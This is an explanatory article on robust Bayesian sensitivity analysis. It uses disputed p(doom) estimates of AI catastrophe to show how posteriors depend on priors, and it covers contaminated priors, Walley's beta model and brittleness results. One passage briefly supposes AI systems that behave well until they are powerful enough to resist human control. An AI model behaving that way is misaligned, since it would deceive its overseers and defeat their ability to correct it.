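# Reporting how conclusions about AI risk depend on the prior: robust Bayesian sensitivity analysis

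## Three ways to report a probability of AI catastrophe

Robust Bayesian analysis, or prior sensitivity analysis, is a set of statistical methods for measuring how much a conclusion depends on what someone believed before seeing the evidence. The analyst runs the same calculation from many starting probabilities and publishes all the results. These methods matter most when people's starting probabilities differ widely and there is too little evidence to bring their estimates close together, as is the case with AI risk. People usually give their estimate of that risk as a single number, their "p(doom)", which is the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

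### The p(doom) argument of 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate as ">10% within the next decade". Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). That article suggests the uproar arose because people inside a lab may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, while people outside hear it as they would hear an aircraft manufacturer report a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

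Much of the criticism concerned where the number came from. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, granted that probabilities help people compare beliefs. But he objected that probabilities of AI catastrophe come "mostly from priors and judgment" while the public takes them for expert measurements. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had already argued that governments should not rely on such figures.

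In *The problem with P(doom)*, published in October, the economist Tim Harford (2026) asked what a sensible estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe would look like. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasters accountable by tying each forecast to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. This doesn't work for a forecast that everyone dies, because nobody would be left to check it. Harford preferred a project of Tetlock's in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, starting at a thousand deaths, because people can observe those and perhaps learn something about the larger ones. These forecasters put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

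Hubinger's probability is at least twice the forecasters', even though it covers a worse event and a shorter period. Nobody can tell from the numbers whether Hubinger has seen evidence that the forecasters lack or the two started from different priors.

Agreement between reported probabilities is just as hard to interpret. In November, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models a standard survey question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, and reported the results in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question gave a median of 5%, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 0% and 70%. Kauk thinks the models' agreement probably reflects their training data, including published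 polls of experts, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. The 241 answers may therefore repeat a few earlier estimates.

Gowers (2026) wrote *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* as a mathematician fairly new to the subject, having agreed to advise an AI safety institute while unsure how much to worry. Reported probabilities of AI catastrophe should help readers in this position. Gowers remarks that in some circles a 30% chance of extinction within five years is not an extreme position. A reader who hears 10% from one expert and 30% from another needs a little arithmetic to work out how to respond.

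### Bayes' rule in odds form

Arbital's online math explainer *Bayes' rule* uses the example of a medical test for an invented disease that 20% of the screened patients have. A chemical strip turns black for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones. Out of 100 patients, 20 are sick, and 18 of those get a black strip. The other 80 are healthy, and 24 of those get a black strip. So 18 of the 42 patients with black strips are sick, which means a patient with a black strip has a 43% chance of being sick.

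The 20% is the prior, the probability that someone gives to a hypothesis before counting the evidence. The 43% is the posterior, the probability after counting it. A likelihood is the probability of the observed evidence if a given hypothesis is true, so the likelihood here is 90% for sickness and 30% for health. People often confuse this with the probability of the hypothesis. The strip turns black for 90% of the sick, but most people with a black strip are healthy. Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 3, which means a black strip is three times as probable if the patient is sick as if the patient is healthy.

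The last term is odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. In these terms Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on evidence, is a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

For the patient that is 1/4 × 3 = 3/4, or three sick people for every four healthy ones, and 3 out of 7 is 43% again. In symbols, with $H$ for the hypothesis and $E$ for the evidence:

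$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

This follows from the more familiar version of the rule, $P(H \mid E) = P(H)\,P(E \mid H)/P(E)$. Dividing this equation by the same one for "not $H$" cancels $P(E)$ and leaves the evidence as a ratio of two likelihoods. As the LessWrong wiki's *Likelihood ratio* points out, we only need to know how many times larger one likelihood is than the other, not the likelihoods themselves. This helps with AI because it is very hard to put a probability on some strange behavior turning up in a test of a new model. It is somewhat less hard to judge whether the behavior would be more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, and by roughly what factor.

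### One finding, four priors

Suppose researchers report a finding about AI systems that is five times as probable if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. (The 5 is made up, and estimating such a number honestly is most of the work.) Four people read the report and accept the 5, but they have different priors and agree on everything else.

| Prior | Prior odds | Odds after multiplying by 5 | Posterior |
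|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 5 to 999 | about 0.5% |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 5 to 99 | about 4.8% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 5 to 9 | about 36% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | about 83% |

For the two readers with low priors, the finding multiplies the probability by nearly five. A probability of 50% can at most double, though its odds still grow fivefold. No two readers end up closer together, and the gap between the first and the last grows from about 50 percentage points to about 83, even though they agree completely about the evidence.

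Suppose the researcher who made the finding has a prior of 10%. They could publish the posterior of 36%, the Bayes factor of 5, or the whole row of results.

### The bare posterior

A reader learns from "36%" what the author now believes, all things considered. That is what they need to predict what the author will do, and it is enough if they trust the author's judgment more than their own. Other readers need to know how much of the figure comes from the prior and how much from the evidence, which they can't work out from the posterior alone. A posterior of 10%, the threshold in Hubinger's post, could come from a prior of about 2% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, or from a prior of 0.1% and much stronger evidence, with a ratio of 111. It could also come from a prior of 50% that the evidence has since lowered, or from a prior of 10% with no evidence at all. Gold suspects something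 close to the last of these. Hubinger may well have an answer, but readers can't infer it from the figure.

People who are far more worried than Gold dislike the practice for a related reason. Max Harms, a very pessimistic alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to a reviewer who had called fellow pessimists overconfident. Harms wrote that the reviewer knew almost nothing about the experiences and priors behind the pessimists' posteriors, and gave this as a large part of the reason for detesting the "P(doom)" meme.

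A bare number often leaves the event unclear too. Some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, and others include the collapse of civilization or humanity losing control of society (Scribner 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* lists published figures from 0.0005 to about 1. Some cover any existential catastrophe by 2070, some cover AI killing literally everyone, and a few assume that nobody works on the problem. This problem is easier to fix than the other one because an author can define the event in a sentence, but no style of reporting does so automatically.

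### The likelihood ratio alone

Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk argued for the second kind of report in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In their example, Jane and James want to know whether a coin is fair. Both start with a 20% probability that it is a trick coin, which would land heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane gets five heads and raises her probability of a trick coin to 65%. James gets four heads and a tail and raises his to 39%.

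Jane and James can combine their evidence by multiplying their likelihood ratios and applying their shared prior once. Jane's flips are about 7.6 times as probable with a trick coin as with a fair one ($1.5^5$), and James's about 2.5 times ($1.5^4 \times 0.5$). The combined ratio is about 19, which turns their prior odds of 1 to 4 into nearly 5 to 1, or 83%. This is higher than either person's own posterior. Averaging the two posteriors may seem a natural compromise, but it gives 52%, which is much too low because each posterior already includes the same low prior and averaging doesn't correct for the repetition.

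A reader who learns only that the finding has a likelihood ratio of 5 can apply it to any prior and ignore the author's. But readers have to do that calculation themselves to know how worried to be, since the same ratio leaves one person at 0.5% and another at 83%, depending on their priors. Salamon and Rayhawk also warn that the ratios people combine must come from independent evidence. If Jane and James had watched the same five flips, multiplying their ratios would count those flips twice and push both of them to a more extreme view than the evidence supports.

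Readers can also mistake other ratios for a likelihood ratio. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The fivefold ratio between these figures compares the probability of catastrophe in two scenarios, whereas a likelihood ratio compares the probability of the evidence under two hypotheses. Someone who accepts both figures and thinks the two scenarios are equally probable and the only ones possible has a prior of 6% for catastrophe. Learning that progress is rapid would raise that to 10%, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.7.

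The likelihood ratio itself depends partly on priors, because "no catastrophe" covers at least two different futures, one where AI never becomes very powerful and one where it does and people keep control of it. Suppose the finding has a probability of 5% in the first future, 30% in the second and 50% if catastrophe is coming. An author who thinks the first future is four times as probable as the second gets an average of 10% for "no catastrophe" and a likelihood ratio of 5. An author who thinks the second is four times as probable as the first gets an average of 25% and a ratio of 2. Both would publish their ratio as a measure of the evidence alone, although it also depends on how probable they think each future is.

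### The whole row

The third report gives the table. Readers can find the row nearest to their own prior and read across without converting odds. They can also see how the same finding changes the probability for people with other priors. The prior and the evidence are in separate columns, so critics can say which one they dispute. This partly answers Gold's objection. If there is no evidence behind a person's p(doom), the likelihood ratio should be 1, and the table shows every posterior equal to its prior.

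However, the range of posteriors depends on which priors someone chooses for the table. The four priors above give posteriors from 0.5% to 83%, but without the 50% prior, the highest would be 36% on the same evidence. The table also doesn't weight the rows, so a reader like Gowers, who has no settled prior, can see how much the conclusion depends on the prior but gets no help choosing one. A reader who does have a view can still pick the wrong row, because the left-hand column is for what they believed before the finding. Someone who has already updated from 10% to 36% on the finding and then looks up 36% as their prior will count the finding twice and arrive at 74%.

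The likelihood ratio is 5 in every row, and the assumptions behind it stay fixed while the prior varies by a factor of 500. These assumptions include the choice of hypotheses, the weights on the different futures without a catastrophe, and the judgment that two pieces of evidence are independent. A wide spread of posteriors can then look like a full account of the uncertainty even though the author has varied only the prior.

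Whether the third report is worth the effort therefore depends on two questions. What can decision-makers, who must act on answers ranging from 0.5% to 83%, learn from it that they can't learn from a single number or a bare ratio? And which contestable assumptions remain after the author has varied the prior?

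## Theory: computing the range of posteriors over a set of priors

A table of four priors still depends on which four the analyst chose. Robust Bayesian analysis replaces them with a set of every prior the analyst considers reasonable, without assigning weights to them. The analyst applies Bayes' rule to each prior and reports the range of posteriors, from lowest to highest. A conclusion is robust if it holds for every prior in the set. For example, if the priors for catastrophe run from 0.1% to 50% and the evidence favors catastrophe with a likelihood ratio of 5, the posteriors run from about 0.5% to 83%. It is then a robust conclusion that the probability of catastrophe is below 85%, but not that it is above 1%, because the lowest posteriors fall under that threshold.

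The set of priors is usually infinite, so much of the theory is about how to describe it briefly and how to find the lowest and highest posterior values without checking every prior.

### Origins

I. J. Good, the British mathematician who later introduced the idea of an intelligence explosion, began this work in the 1950s. Good thought that prior information is usually too vague for any single prior to express (Sivaganesan 1993, *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*). Good also held that people find it easier to state a set of priors than to settle on one, according to the review *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read 2021).

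In 1973 the statistician James Dickey applied similar thinking to scientific reports. Readers of a paper have different priors, so Dickey wanted authors to show how the data would change many possible opinions, instead of only one as was usual in Bayesian reports.

James Berger revived the subject in 1984 with the essay *The robust Bayesian viewpoint*. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes Berger's standard that a good answer should roughly match the posterior from any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of how the data arose. This standard is demanding, and how demanding depends on which priors and models count as reasonable.

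### Ways to define a set of priors

For a yes-or-no hypothesis, a prior is a single number $p$, and the natural set is an interval. If the likelihood ratio is $L$, the posterior is

$$\frac{Lp}{1-p+Lp}$$

This rises steadily with $p$, so the analyst only has to calculate the two ends.

Many questions are about an unknown quantity, such as the yearly probability of a serious accident. A prior for a quantity is a distribution, and infinitely many distributions fit any short description of what someone believes. One solution is to use a parametric family, where the analyst picks a standard shape, such as the normal distribution, and lets its mean or variance vary between limits. Gary Chamberlain and Edward Leamer did this for regression models in 1976 by varying the variance of a normal prior. The calculations are easy, but every prior in the set has the same shape, which the analyst may have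 picked for convenience.

A set can also contain every distribution, of any shape, that has certain quantiles. A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it. The quartiles, for example, have 25%, 50% and 75% below them. Experts can often supply quantiles even when they couldn't draw a whole curve. Ruggeri, in *Bayesian Robustness*, describes a study of gas escapes from a city's cast-iron pipes, in which company experts gave opinions about eight types of pipe. When the analysts fixed three quantiles of these opinions, the estimated failure rate for the worst type (narrow, shallow pipes under streets) ranged from 0.15 to 0.31 per kilometer per year, which overlapped with the range for wider shallow pipes under streets. With seven quantiles the range shrank to between 0.19 and 0.25, above the range for every other type, so the conclusion that these pipes were the worst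 became robust.

The last common method starts from a single prior and allows for some error in it. The analyst states a base prior $\pi_0$ and a fraction $\varepsilon$, and the set contains every mixture of the form

$$\pi = (1-\varepsilon)\,\pi_0 + \varepsilon\, q$$

where $q$ is some other distribution. Statisticians call $q$ the contamination. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe $\varepsilon$ as the amount of error in the base prior that the analyst thinks possible. They considered several restrictions on $q$, but Peter Huber had already worked out the range of posteriors in 1973 for the case where $q$ can be anything.

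### The bounds for a contaminated prior

Suppose a researcher has a base prior of 10% for an AI catastrophe and sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1. The contamination can put any probability between 0 and 1 on catastrophe. The lowest prior in the set is therefore 0.9 × 10% = 9%, and the highest is 9% + 10% = 19%. The researcher then makes a finding that has a likelihood of 0.5 if catastrophe is coming and 0.1 if it isn't. The posteriors at the two ends are:

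$$\frac{0.09 \times 0.5}{0.09 \times 0.5 + 0.91 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.045}{0.136} \approx 33\%$$

$$\frac{0.19 \times 0.5}{0.19 \times 0.5 + 0.81 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.095}{0.176} \approx 54\%$$

The base prior alone gives a posterior of 36%. Allowing for error in that prior extends the range 18 percentage points upwards but less than 3 points downwards, because reassigning a tenth of the total probability to an unlikely hypothesis nearly doubles its prior, while reassigning it to the alternatives lowers that prior only slightly.

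This asymmetry is larger when the base prior is lower. With a base prior of 0.1% and the same $\varepsilon$, the priors run from 0.09% to about 10% and the posteriors from 0.4% to 36%. The highest prior in a contaminated set is never below $\varepsilon$. Someone who picks 0.1 as a modest margin for error has therefore accepted a prior of at least 10% for catastrophe as reasonable, whatever their base prior was.

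Huber's general result also covers hypotheses that come in several versions. Let $A$ be the hypothesis of interest, $P_0$ its posterior under the base prior, and $m$ the average likelihood of the data under the base prior. Write $a$ for the part of the contamination's average likelihood that comes from versions of $A$, and $b$ for the part that comes from everything else. For any contamination the posterior of $A$ is

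$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m P_0 + \varepsilon a}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon a + \varepsilon b}$$

which rises with $a$ and falls with $b$. To make it as large as possible, put the whole contamination on the version of $A$ with the highest likelihood, $\ell_A$. Then $a = \ell_A$ and $b = 0$. To make it as small as possible, put the whole contamination on the rival with the highest likelihood, $\ell_{\text{not }A}$. This gives

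$$\text{highest} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m P_0 + \varepsilon\,\ell_A}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,\ell_A} \qquad \text{lowest} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m P_0}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m + \varepsilon\,\ell_{\text{not }A}}$$

In the researcher's case, $m$ is 0.14 and $P_0$ is 36%, and the formulas give the same 33% and 54%. But the likelihood of 0.1 may be an average over the two futures without a catastrophe described earlier, with a likelihood of 0.05 if AI never becomes very powerful and 0.3 if it does and people keep control of it. Because the finding is much more likely in the second future than on average, putting all the contamination there lowers the minimum posterior from 33% to 29%.

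Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from safety engineering, gives only the worst posterior from a set of priors. *Bayes' Theorem for Choquet Capacities* (Wasserman and Kadane, 1990) derives an upper bound on the posterior probability for sets of priors more generally. *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) extends that result to cases where the likelihood is also uncertain.

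The weakness of Huber's set is that its extreme members put a tenth of all the probability on a single point, and the data determine which point. Hardly anyone holds such a prior for a continuous quantity, and Ruggeri lists the set with unrestricted contamination among the "useless classes" that are easy to compute. Sivaganesan studied a stricter version, in which the contaminated prior must keep a single peak in the same place as the base prior. In one example, the base prior for an unknown quantity is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, a measurement has a standard error of 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The table shows the range of posteriors for an interval that has a 95% posterior under the base prior. The middle column applies Huber's formulas to the same example.

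| Measurement | Any contamination | Single peak required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% to 96% | 94.5% to 95.1% |
| 3 | 55% to 97% | 86% to 96% |

Requiring a single peak removes most of the uncertainty when the measurement agrees with the base prior, but the range stays fairly wide when the measurement is far from what that prior predicts. Sivaganesan also applies the method to a child who scores 115 on an intelligence test, using a base prior with a mean of 100. The posterior probability that the child's true ability is above 100 is between 89% and 91%, so the exact prior hardly matters in this case.

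### Two priors with the same quartiles

An analyst might hope that a few well-chosen questions would pin down the prior closely enough. Berger gave a counterexample in 1985, which Ruggeri reproduces. An expert thinks an unknown quantity is equally likely to be above or below 0 and has a 50% chance of being between −1 and 1. The expert adds that the distribution is symmetric with a single peak. A normal distribution with variance 2.19 fits all of this, and so does a Cauchy distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. The expert then sees a measurement $x$ with a standard error of 1, and the two priors give these posterior means:

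| Measurement $x$ | Cauchy prior | Normal prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1.27 | 1.37 |
| 4.5 | 4.09 | 3.09 |
| 10 | 9.80 | 6.87 |

For ordinary measurements, the choice between the normal and Cauchy priors barely matters. But at 4.5 the two estimates are one standard error apart, and at 10 they are nearly three apart. The normal prior pulls every measurement 31% of the way back towards 0, however surprising it is. The Cauchy prior pulls surprising measurements back much less, because it doesn't make large values very improbable. It puts about 7% of its probability above 4.5, compared with about 0.1% for the normal prior, and what the expert said is consistent with both figures.

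Requiring a single peak doesn't help here, since both priors already have one. To choose between them, the expert would have to judge the tails, for example by estimating the probability of a value above 4.5, and people have little experience with events that rare. Estimates of catastrophe have the same problem, because a catastrophe is usually in the tail of the forecaster's distribution. Two forecasters can agree on the median and quartiles for the damage AI will do this century and still disagree by a factor of 60 about the probability of extreme cases.

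### Reporting a set and averaging over it

Averaging a set of priors into one number gives a different posterior depending on whether the averaging comes before or after the update. Take the four priors of 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% and the finding with likelihoods of 0.5 and 0.1. With equal weights, the average prior is about 15%, which gives a posterior of 47%. Calculating the four posteriors first and then averaging them gives 31%.

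The two answers differ because Bayes' rule should also update the weights on the two priors, and averaging the posteriors with equal weights skips that update. The person with the 50% prior gave the finding a 30% probability, and the person with the 0.1% prior gave it about 10%. The finding is therefore evidence for the first person's prior over the second's, by a ratio of about 3 to 1.

Even with correct arithmetic, someone has to choose the weights. If the two lowest priors get 40% each and the two highest get 10% each, the posterior falls from 47% to 26%. The weights are a prior over priors, and people will disagree about them just as they do about the original prior, with little evidence to settle the matter. An analyst with good reasons for particular weights should use them, which gives an ordinary Bayesian analysis with one prior. Reporting results for a set of priors is for analysts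 without such reasons. Giacomini and colleagues describe a decision-maker who finds every prior in the set plausible and can't judge which is more credible.

Giacomini and colleagues describe a method for an intermediate case, in which the analyst can put weights on several models but has only a set of priors within some of them. The analyst averages over the models but keeps the sets of priors, so the result is still a range, though a narrower one.

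Statisticians also disagree about what a set of priors means. Most robust Bayesians think that one of the priors is right, or would be right if the analyst had time to think it through, and use the set to express uncertainty about which. Walley (2002), in *Reconciling frequentist properties with the likelihood principle*, does not assume that any single prior in the set is plausible. Walley chooses the set for how well its conclusions perform, and shows that a contaminated set with $\varepsilon$ slightly above one half gives conclusions that are unlikely to be misleading, whatever the truth is. However, these conclusions are often too cautious to be informative. For a base prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 5, an $\varepsilon$ of one half gives priors from 5% to 55% and posteriors from 21% to 86%.

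### Global ranges and local sensitivity

A range over a whole set is a global measure of sensitivity. A local measure is the rate at which the posterior changes when the analyst moves one prior slightly. For a yes-or-no hypothesis this is the derivative of the posterior,

$$\frac{L}{(1-p+Lp)^2}$$

which is about 2.6 for a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 5. Near 10%, then, each extra percentage point of prior adds about 2.6 points of posterior. This is accurate for small changes and misleading for large ones. It predicts a posterior of 59% for a prior of 19%, where the true figure is 54%, and a posterior of 138% for a prior of 50%.

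People's priors for AI catastrophe differ by factors of hundreds, so readers can learn little about the disagreement from a local measure. Such a measure is more useful for finding which part of a complicated prior deserves more work. In Ruggeri's example about accidents at a company, the expected number of accidents per worker in 1988 was anywhere between 0.05 and 0.58 when only the quartiles of the prior were fixed. A local measure showed that the lowest quarter of the prior contributed most to this spread. Splitting that quarter into two intervals, each with its own probability, narrowed the range to between 0.15 and 0.24.

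Global analysis has been rarer in practice than its supporters hoped. Ruggeri reports very few applications of the full methods and partly blames a lack of software. Most analysts instead compare a handful of priors. Even this can be slow for complicated models, because each new prior requires refitting the model, which can take hours or days.

Bartoš, Marsman and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Bayes Factor Sensitivity Analysis via Posterior Density Ratios*, found a way to avoid most of this work for Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is a likelihood ratio between hypotheses that may leave some quantity open, such as the size of an effect. The likelihood of such a hypothesis is an average over a prior for the open quantity, so the Bayes factor depends on that prior too. Suppose the analyst wants to know how it changes with the prior's width, $\gamma$. Their method has three steps:

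1. Calculate the Bayes factor in the usual way for one reference width, $\gamma_0$.
2. Treat the width as one more unknown, give it a uniform prior over the range of interest, and fit this larger model once.
3. Read off the Bayes factor for every other width from the posterior distribution of $\gamma$.

The last step works because the prior on $\gamma$ is flat. The height of its posterior curve at each width is then proportional to the probability of the data at that width, and so

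$$BF(\gamma) = BF(\gamma_0) \times \frac{p(\gamma \mid \text{data})}{p(\gamma_0 \mid \text{data})}$$

The analyst uses the uniform distribution on $\gamma$, which is a prior over priors, only for computation, and it cancels out of the answer. Bartoš and colleagues also found an efficient way to estimate the heights of the curve. In a test with a known answer, the estimation error stayed within 1% to 2% even at the edges of the range. The method works best when only a few features of the prior vary at once.

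They tried the method on nine experiments by the psychologist Daryl Bem that seemed to show precognition. Calculating the Bayes factor separately for ten prior widths took about 13 minutes, and the new method took less than one. The Bayes factor in favor of precognition was above 100 for nearly every width, but when they included models that allow for publication bias, it was close to or below 1 over the whole range. The conclusion therefore depended more on whether the models allowed for publication bias than on the width of the prior.

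### When evidence narrows the range

Bayesians often defend priors by pointing out that enough data will overwhelm them. Suppose two readers with priors of 0.1% and 50% receive a series of independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 5.

| Findings | Posterior from 0.1% | Posterior from 50% | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 83% | 83 |
| 2 | 2.4% | 96% | 94 |
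| 4 | 38% | 99.8% | 61 |
| 6 | 94% | 99.99% | 6 |
| 8 | 99.7% | over 99.99% | 0.3 |

The readers do end up agreeing, but the gap between them almost doubles first. Measured in odds they never get any closer. Every finding multiplies both readers' odds by 5, so the second reader's odds are always 999 times the first's. Their probabilities converge only because both odds become so large that the probabilities are squeezed up against 100%. This takes about eight findings, with a combined likelihood ratio of nearly 400,000. Evidence about AI catastrophe is nowhere near that strong, and a report that combines one or two moderate findings should expect its range to widen. (With some sets the range widens whichever way the result turns out, which Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, call dilation.)

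David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about agreement in 1962. Suppose two people see the same endless series of observations, and neither gives zero probability to anything the other thinks might happen. Then each should be certain that their forecasts of future observations will eventually become almost identical. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) mention the theorem in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* as a link between the ideals of agreement among Bayesians and convergence on the truth.

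The theorem does not establish how long agreement will take. It also concerns forecasts of further observations in the same series, but the dispute about AI is about an event that can happen only once. The geneticist and statistician A. W. F. Edwards was scathing about the general claim that moderate amounts of data make the prior unimportant: "The less said about this 'defence' the better." Owhadi and Scovel's *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, a blog post that updates the paper of the same name, quotes him with some sympathy.

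More data doesn't help if the hypotheses in dispute predict the same data. One person may think AI systems will behave well until they are powerful enough to resist human control, and another may think they will always behave well. Years of good behavior from weak systems have a likelihood ratio of 1 between these views, so neither person's odds between them change. Economists have a similar problem with models in which the data can only narrow a quantity down to an interval. Giacomini and colleagues point out that an analyst with a single prior still gets a precise-looking estimate inside the interval, but even with unlimited data, where it falls depends entirely on the prior. They recommend reporting the range of posteriors next to that estimate.

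### Vacuous priors and Walley's beta model

An analyst who wants to assume nothing might allow every prior between 0 and 1. The posteriors then also range from 0 to 1, whatever the evidence. Excluding priors of exactly 0 and 1, which no evidence can change, doesn't narrow this range, because every posterior in between still comes from some prior. The odds of that prior are the posterior odds divided by the likelihood ratio. For example, if the evidence favors catastrophe by a million to one, a prior of about one in 99 million gives a posterior of 1%. The set contains priors arbitrarily close to 0, so some posteriors stay close to 0 however strong the evidence is. Statisticians call such a set vacuous. To learn anything from evidence, the analyst has to rule out some extreme priors in advance.

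Peter Walley's imprecise beta model shows how mild this restriction can be. Suppose the probability of a catastrophe is the same unknown number $\theta$ every year, and that the years are independent. The prior for $\theta$ is a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers describe it: its mean $t$, and its strength $s$, which is the number of years of observation that the prior counts for. Its density is proportional to

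$$\theta^{\,st-1}(1-\theta)^{\,s(1-t)-1}$$

The likelihood of $n$ years without a catastrophe is $(1-\theta)^n$. Multiplying the two gives another beta distribution, with strength $s+n$ and mean

$$\frac{st}{s+n}$$

This mean is also the probability of a catastrophe next year. The analyst fixes $s$ and allows every $t$ between 0 and 1. Before observations, the probability for next year can be anything from 0 to 1, just as with a vacuous prior. After $n$ quiet years, it lies between 0 and $s/(n+s)$. Analysts usually set $s$ to 1 or 2. After 10 quiet years, the upper limit is 9% if $s$ is 1 and 17% if $s$ is 2. After 100 quiet years, these limits fall to about 1% and 2%.

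The range narrows because $s$ limits how much weight the prior gets relative to the data. A person can start out almost sure of a catastrophe every year, but with $s = 1$ that opinion counts for only as much as one year of data, and quiet years soon outweigh it. If the analyst allowed $s$ to be any size, the upper limit would be 1 for every $n$. The lower limit stays at 0 throughout the quiet years, so the model can bound the risk from above but can't show that it is greater than zero. Raising $s$ from 1 to 2 nearly doubles the upper limit once there are many years of data.

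For AI, the larger problem is the assumption that the risk is the same every year. AI systems in 2026 can do much more than those of 2016, so a decade without a catastrophe from weaker systems is less evidence about next year's risk than the formula implies.

### Brittleness

Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan showed that the range of posteriors can be as wide as possible even when the set of priors looks quite restrictive, which they called brittleness. Their results concern an unknown distribution over continuous outcomes, such as measurements between 0 and 1, and a quantity that depends on it, such as its mean. The prior is a probability distribution over all the distributions that might have produced the data.

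One of their theorems is about priors that share a finite number of features. In their main example the analyst specifies how probable each possible value of the mean is, and may do the same for the average square, the average cube and so on, up to some number $k$ of such averages. Everything else is left open. The set contains every prior that fits. With suitable uniform choices for these averages, the prior estimate of the mean is 0.5. The analyst then makes a single observation, accurate to within $\delta$. The highest posterior estimate of the mean is at least

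$$1 - 4e\left(\frac{2k\delta}{e}\right)^{1/(2k+1)}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. If $k$ is 1 and the observation is accurate to within a millionth, this is 0.90. By symmetry the lowest estimate is at most 0.10. So everyone in the set agreed on the prior for the very quantity they wanted to estimate, and one observation, wherever it falls, can lead them to nearly opposite conclusions. A larger $k$ helps at a given accuracy, but there is always some finer accuracy at which the problem returns. More observations don't cure it.

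Their other theorem shows that two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data even if their models give almost the same probability to every event. This can happen with any amount of data, as long as the outcomes are continuous and the measurements are precise enough. The theorem requires roughly that the probability of an outcome falling in a small interval shrinks to zero with the interval's width, a condition that most standard models for continuous data satisfy.

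The paper gives a simple example of how this happens. An analyst uses a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1, with a parameter $\theta$ that is also between 0 and 1. When $\theta$ is near 1, most outcomes are near 1. The analyst observes 0.5 and estimates the mean at about 0.5. A second model is the same except that, in every distribution with $\theta$ below 0.999, outcomes in a very narrow gap around 0.5 are a billion times less probable. Because the gap is so narrow, the two models make almost the same predictions. But under the second model, an observation of 0.5 is nearly impossible unless $\theta$ is at least 0.999, so the estimate of the mean jumps to almost 1.

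In terms of Bayes' rule, altering the model has produced an enormous likelihood ratio that the data does not justify. Owhadi and colleagues quantified this effect by requiring the probability each distribution gives the data to be within a factor $\alpha$ of a reference value, so that two distributions can differ by a factor of at most $\alpha^2$. In their example, the highest prior value for the quantity of interest is 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, and the highest posterior value has odds of $\alpha^2$ to 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, every distribution gives the data the same probability, so the range does not change. If $\alpha$ is 2, the upper limit rises to 80%, and if $\alpha$ is 10, it rises to 99%. When the limit applies to each observation separately, the factors multiply. With a factor of 2 per observation, five observations raise the upper limit to 99.9%. Owhadi and colleagues conclude that learning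 and robustness conflict, since data can be informative only if different distributions give it different probabilities.

One objection is that nobody would hold the priors that cause this problem, because they have gaps exactly where the data fell and an analyst would have to construct them after seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the worst prior in a sensitivity analysis always depends on the data. Huber's bounds, for example, put the contamination at the point with the highest likelihood. They add that such priors are not isolated cases, because the number of ways to construct them grows with the amount of data.

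In the comments on Owhadi and Scovel's post, the discussion moved to a related kind of fragility in which the data also vary. The statistician Christian Hennig argued that Bayesians choose their priors and can avoid the bad ones "because they look silly". Hennig also suggested requiring smooth or single-peaked distributions, which would rule out sudden gaps. Owhadi and Scovel partly agreed: if the unknown parameter has a bounded range and the model is correct, a prior that gives some probability to every neighborhood of the range is safe. But they replied that if the model is wrong, even a smooth and sensible prior can be fragile.

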